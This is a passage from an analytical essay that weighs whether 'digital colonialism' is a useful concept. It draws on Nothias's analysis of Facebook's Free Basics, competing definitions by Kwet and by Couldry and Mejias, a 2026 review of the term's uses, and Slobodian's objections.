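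The claim that Free Basics contributed to violence has the least support. The service reached Myanmar in 2016, and Nothias notes that social media contributed to violence there. Blaming Free Basics in particular would require knowing whether the people who spread or acted on hateful posts had come online through it. Free Basics may also have made rumours harder to check, since users could read a post for free but had to pay to open most other sites.

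If Nothias requires all six features, Free Basics alone has not been shown to be digital colonialism. But he is defining a social system, so the definition probably suits a whole company or industry better than a single product. If it were applied to Facebook as a whole, the company's moderators and data centres would also count as evidence, and the case would be much stronger.

### Where the accounts overlap

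Kwet shares most of Nothias's definition. He too describes a few companies with global reach, which keep poorer countries dependent and take labour and minerals as well as money and data. He points out that the Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies more than 70% of the world's cobalt, and that a content moderator in India may earn as little as $3,500 a year. He includes violence, mainly by the police and armies that buy the technology, and treats cultural influence as a result of owning the system. He leaves only benevolence out of his definition. He gives examples of it, such as free devices for schools, but on his theory the ownership would be just as colonial if the owners were openly greedy. Unlike Kwet, Nothias does not specify the United States, so a Chinese company with enough power would also fit his definition.

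Like Nothias, Couldry and Mejias are concerned with data and profit, and argue that a few actors are claiming resources on a global scale. Their view of norms and benevolence is also close to his, since they take the old empires' talk of progress and salvation seriously and find its successor in slogans such as "AI for Social Good". But for them, something can be data colonialism without involving labour, minerals or dependence on particular products. They also give physical violence a smaller role than it had in historical colonialism, and put more weight on symbolic and economic harm.

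Nothias's definition is broader than the others, but it lists things that occur together without explaining why they do. Kwet proposes one cause from which the rest is supposed to follow, and Couldry and Mejias propose another, so it is fairly clear what would count against them. Kwet's account would be undermined if countries that owned their software and cables were dominated in the same way, and Couldry and Mejias's if data turned out to be a minor source of wealth. Nothias's definition is also much more specific about who dominates than about who is dominated. It includes no colonised country and no former empire, so the system counts as colonial because its features resemble those of past colonial rule.

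## Whether colonialism is the right word

In his 2020 paper on Free Basics, Nothias treated the "analytical usefulness" of digital colonialism as beyond the paper's scope. For a 2022 seminar at the University of Leeds, he promised to examine the limits and possible contradictions of calls to decolonize technology, but he names none in the abstract of his 2025 article.

Nothias himself raised one difficulty in March 2022, while chairing a panel whose transcript Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues published as *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (2023). The speakers had described projects to bring African and Indigenous languages into software, and he asked whether this work also supports "data expansion across the world".

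Critics object when a voice assistant ignores Zulu, and they also object when a company records Zulu speakers to build one that understands it. If both are colonial, it is hard to see what the company could do that would not be. The panel disagreed about this. Sabelo Mhlambi, who had built a keyboard for African languages, thought it dangerous to open a language to the whole world, because companies that understand it can watch its speakers more closely and keep most of the profit. Nick Couldry would not rule out any technology in advance, and thought machine translation could do real good if communities controlled its design and use. Kathleen Siminyu of the Mozilla Foundation gave the example of Māori speakers who recorded their language to preserve it. When technology companies became interested in the recordings, the Māori were clear that the recordings belonged to them. Her example removes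 the contradiction, at least in principle, because the complaint is about who decides, and a company can meet it by accepting the speakers' refusal.

### Three uses of one term

Other scholars' criticisms are mostly about the word "colonialism", and they are hard to follow because people use the word in different ways. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo tried to sort out these uses in their 2026 review. They cut 1,175 records to 631 by removing duplicates, read 132 in full and kept 51. Two readers chose the studies independently and agreed well, scoring 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

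Northern researchers led most of the studies, and 45 of the 51 are in English. The reviewers point out that the South is still better represented here than in science generally, where its universities produce about 2% of the articles in a major citation index. But they searched only in English and Spanish and left out databases such as African Journals Online. They found no researchers based in North Africa or in much of Asia.

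They distinguish three positions and recommend a different term for each.

| Position | Who colonises | Who is colonised | Recommended term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | Technology companies | Users | Data extractivism |
| New stage | Technology companies | States and institutions | Digital coloniality |
| Continuation | Former imperial or other dominant powers | Historically colonised countries | Digital colonialism |

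On the metaphorical view, companies take people's data much as empires took land. Writers who see a new stage think that a different colonial order has begun, with new rulers and a new geography. Those who see a continuation argue that the same countries remain subordinate, now partly through digital technology. The reviewers prefer this view because it covers work, law, knowledge and mining as well as data. They do not count how many studies take each position, but 92% of the 51 studies have a historical or North–South framework, so only about four can be purely metaphorical.

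The reviewers recommend the word "coloniality" for the new-stage view, which is odd. The definition they use, patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, describes the continuation view almost exactly. They reason that new-stage writers describe power that grew out of colonialism but deny that the old imperial countries are still the main colonisers. One could accept all three positions and still swap the last two labels.

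### Metaphor or fact

The reviewers cite Couldry and Mejias's article on data colonialism, published online in 2018 and in print in 2019, as one example of the metaphorical view, although the pair insist that the colonialism is real. That article is missing from the list of 51 studies. The list includes only the pair's 2021 article, which the reviewers cite in support of continuation. Couldry and Mejias themselves say they are describing a new stage, so their theory fits all three positions, depending on the passage.

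There is a good case for reading "colonialism" as a metaphor. In *Digital Bandung*, an essay for The Ideas Letter, the Boston University historian Quinn Slobodian discusses one of Couldry and Mejias's favourite comparisons. They liken clicking "accept" on a website's terms and conditions to the Requerimiento, a declaration offering submission or enslavement, which Spanish conquerors read to Indigenous people in a language they did not understand. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that one practice led to the other. Slobodian adds that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people never see companies harvesting their data.

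Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism” Propositions for Investigating the Realpolitik of Today’s Networked Ecology*, objects that Couldry and Mejias have an "essentialist" idea of colonialism, which overlooks its material history. This is a fair worry about their method, because anyone who reduces colonialism to one essential act, the appropriation of resources, will easily find colonialism in other settings.

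The literal reading is stronger than these objections suggest, because Couldry and Mejias make two claims when they call colonial extraction "a real, not metaphorical, feature of capitalist accumulation". The modest claim is that a neo-colonial legacy still shapes how capitalism develops. Their example is Free Basics, for which they cite Nothias. This claim is about causes, so its truth doesn't depend on whether data is like land. The bolder claim, which the reviewers' label fits much better, is that taking data is itself a colonial seizure.

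Nothias has also made both comparative and causal claims. In his 2020 definition, he only compares companies to colonial powers. In his interview with NYU, he said that the legacy of colonial power "shapes the entire playbook" of technology companies' expansion. This is a causal claim, which needs much more evidence than a comparison.

Whether taking data is literally colonial depends mostly on the definition of colonialism. Kwet writes that classic colonialism depended on control of territory and infrastructure, on the extraction of labour, knowledge and commodities, and on state power. Facebook controls some infrastructure and extracts a good deal of knowledge, but it governs no territory. Learning more about Facebook would not settle how many of these features colonialism requires.

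Evidence can settle whether a data system has a colonial legacy. In *Uneven development*, Halpern wants scholars to trace data colonialism through specific colonial regimes and their archives instead of making broad analogies between empires and platforms. She thinks colonial ways of working persist in data systems, but not always directly. A researcher following her advice might look for a law, a way of classifying people or a piece of infrastructure that passed from a colonial administration to a present-day company.

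Claims about undersea cables show why this care is necessary. The reviewers cite research by Esther Mwema and Abeba Birhane for the claim that African cables follow the routes of the transatlantic slave trade. They add that Google's Equiano cable, named after the abolitionist Olaudah Equiano, takes the route he took when he was enslaved. But Equiano wrote that slavers carried him to Barbados, and Google's cable connects Africa with Europe. The general claim may still be partly true, since cables often come ashore near port cities that grew with colonial trade. Even then, someone would have to show that the routes give anyone power over Africans today.

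### Who counts as colonised

Some writers describe all internet users as colonised. Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard professor who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", wrote, "We are the native peoples now". The reviewers also cite a 2023 article by Ekaitz Cancela and Jule Goikoetxea that presents Spain, once the ruler of much of the Americas, as an emerging "digital colony" because it has handed many powers to private companies. Writers who see digital colonialism as a continuation of historical colonialism think this broad use of the word overlooks the people whom colonial rule actually harmed, and race in particular.

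Couldry and Mejias think data colonialism reaches everyone, but that its pattern follows the "500-year-old map" of the old empires. Chinmayi Arun found this part of their book *Data Grab* persuasive. In a review quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she writes that they show how the legacy of colonialism makes harms "unevenly distributed".

Nothias's definition, as the reviewers report it, names no colonised group, so Spain could qualify as one. But his history and most of his research are about the Global South, and in a 2020 paper he placed Free Basics in a "historical continuum of South/North inequalities". In the same paper he wanted to get beyond a simple division between North and South. He borrowed the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff's argument that both are caught up in the same worldwide processes, but that the effects tend to show most graphically in the South. Nothias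 probably thinks that everyone lives within the system and that formerly colonised peoples suffer most from it. Couldry and Mejias say something similar.

The speakers on Nothias's panel recognised that formerly colonised peoples are not a single group either. Nanjala Nyabola pointed out that many Ethiopians regard Amharic as an imperial language, although it did not come from Europe. Claudia Magallanes Blanco, a Mexican scholar of Indigenous communication, said that speakers of some variants of Nahuatl and Zapotec have more standing than others, and asked people to stop romanticising Indigenous languages.

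Siminyu described a practical case from her work on the Kiswahili part of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech for training voice software. Standard Kiswahili comes from one dialect, Kiunguja, which missionaries chose without consulting the Swahili people. Schools then taught it, and teachers still correct native speakers for the way they talk at home. Common Voice had 655 hours of Kiswahili, mostly in the standard form, and many contributors said they did not speak like that. Siminyu's team asked linguists to gather material in other widely used dialects, partly to test whether the software would work less well for people who speak them. If so, a Swahili speaker on the coast would be at a disadvantage to other Kenyans as well as to English speakers.

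Researchers could settle some of this dispute by comparing how well platforms moderate posts in Thailand, which no European power colonised, and in former colonies with similar incomes and numbers of users. If the former colonies did worse, that would suggest colonial history matters in a way poverty cannot explain. If there was no difference, companies might simply be neglecting customers who bring in little money. Both sides can agree that Spain depends on foreign companies, so whether to call it a colony is a question of definition.

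### What the word explains

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, argued in 2017 that colonial language was too bold for this subject because it relies on the shock of historically loaded words, and too bland because it stops at vague equivalences. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo quote him at length. Anyone claiming that companies reproduce colonial patterns, he wrote, should check whether those companies set up Western institutions, spread their own languages, and replace local systems of knowledge and work, as colonisers did.

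Casilli preferred "coloniality". The term does not depend on an exact match with the colonial past, so he thought it less likely to trivialise what colonised people went through. It also draws attention to the hidden labour behind digital services and to what is happening inside the countries concerned, so that they do not appear frozen in time.

The panel's examples are the best reply to his objection, although they also support his choice of word. A decision by missionaries can explain why Common Voice had so much standard Kiswahili, whereas the wish for profit cannot, because Mozilla gives the recordings away. Nyabola gives a similar account of Kenyan government websites. Kenyans had to go online for a passport, a driving licence or tax registration, and in 2022 none of these sites was in Kiswahili. Only 12% of Kenyans used a personal computer, so many people had to pay for transport to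 a cybercafe and for an attendant to fill in the forms. The Kenyan government designed this system, but it works in English largely because of British rule. In both cases colonial history explains something that corporate power does not, and neither case requires a foreign company to be ruling anyone.

In *Anticolonial Platform Studies*, Lim (2025) makes a more ambitious argument of this kind, using the East India Company's rule in British Malaya to explain how platforms' classification of users inflames ethnic conflict. The Company is a better precedent than most because it was a business that also governed. But advertisers have their own reasons to sort people into groups, so Lim's explanation is only needed if colonial categories or methods influenced the ones platforms use now.

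Slobodian doubts that talk of empire adds much to the analysis. During the Cold War, poorer countries already worried that choosing the wrong policies would drive American companies away, and he thinks "transnational corporate power" describes the problem well enough. Nothias's own comparison between Free Basics and free infant formula tends to support him. The formula scandal dates from the 1970s and involved Nestlé, a company from Switzerland, which had no colonies.

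A defender of the term could answer that profit explains why companies come, while history helps explain why they meet so little resistance. Nothias reports that by early 2018 only 22 African countries had a data protection or privacy framework. The reviewers cite the legal scholar Olufunmilayo Arewa, who blames a colonial legal inheritance for many African countries' reliance on hastily copied foreign laws. One could test this by checking whether countries that inherited less colonial law regulated technology companies sooner.

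Slobodian also complains that critics have a crude picture of empire, with colonisers on one side and the colonised on the other. Real empires, he says, saved money by ruling through local middlemen, or compradors. His complaint is true of some of the literature, but it is a reason to make the comparison more carefully rather than drop it. Kwet already describes South African officials and business leaders who helped American companies. Free Basics also relied on intermediaries, including Facebook's main partner in Africa, Airtel Africa, which was the subsidiary of an Indian phone company. Airtel promised to launch the service in all 17 of its African markets while activists in India were fighting to keep it out of their country. A good colonial analysis would include what Airtel gained from the partnership.

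Slobodian next objects that people enjoy what technology companies give them. Couldry and Mejias write of a "myth of convenience", but the pleasures are partly real, and Slobodian asks what critics will do if people do not want to be liberated. Yet he also points out that imperial trade brought sugar, tea and coffee to European workers, so enjoyment doesn't rule out a colonial relationship. Those workers were not the people who cut the cane, just as someone who enjoys a feed free of violent posts is usually not the moderator who had to look at them. The objection still counts against treating people as victims simply because they use an app.

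Slobodian's point about share ownership is harder to answer. More than half of Americans have money in large technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, so they profit from the harvesting of their own data. He suggests calling them "digital creoles" and finds it hard to think of a parallel in the history of empires. Defenders of the term can reply that a small holding gives no control, and Slobodian mentions that special classes of shares protect the people in charge. He also limits his point to the Global North, so it mainly weakens the view that every user is colonised and has little bearing on the claim about historically colonised countries.

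Slobodian concedes that the word "empire" can mobilise people against real injustices, such as polluting data centres. Schneider thinks those who use colonial language should also be ready to learn from past struggles against empires. Slobodian does this to some extent when he imagines a "Silicon Bandung", after the 1955 conference of Asian and African states in Indonesia, and approves of Brazil's legal action against Elon Musk's X. But he prefers economic terms, and he praises technology workers who talk about walkouts and strikes.

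There is less evidence than one might expect that accusing companies of colonialism mobilises people. Indian campaigners beat Free Basics mainly with arguments about net neutrality. Nothias thought African countries were well suited to the accusation because anti-colonial feeling is still strong in their politics, but little protest followed. Many African activists were busy with internet shutdowns, though, so this is not a clean test. A fairer test would compare campaigns that accused companies of colonialism with campaigns about privacy or competition to see which got regulators to act.
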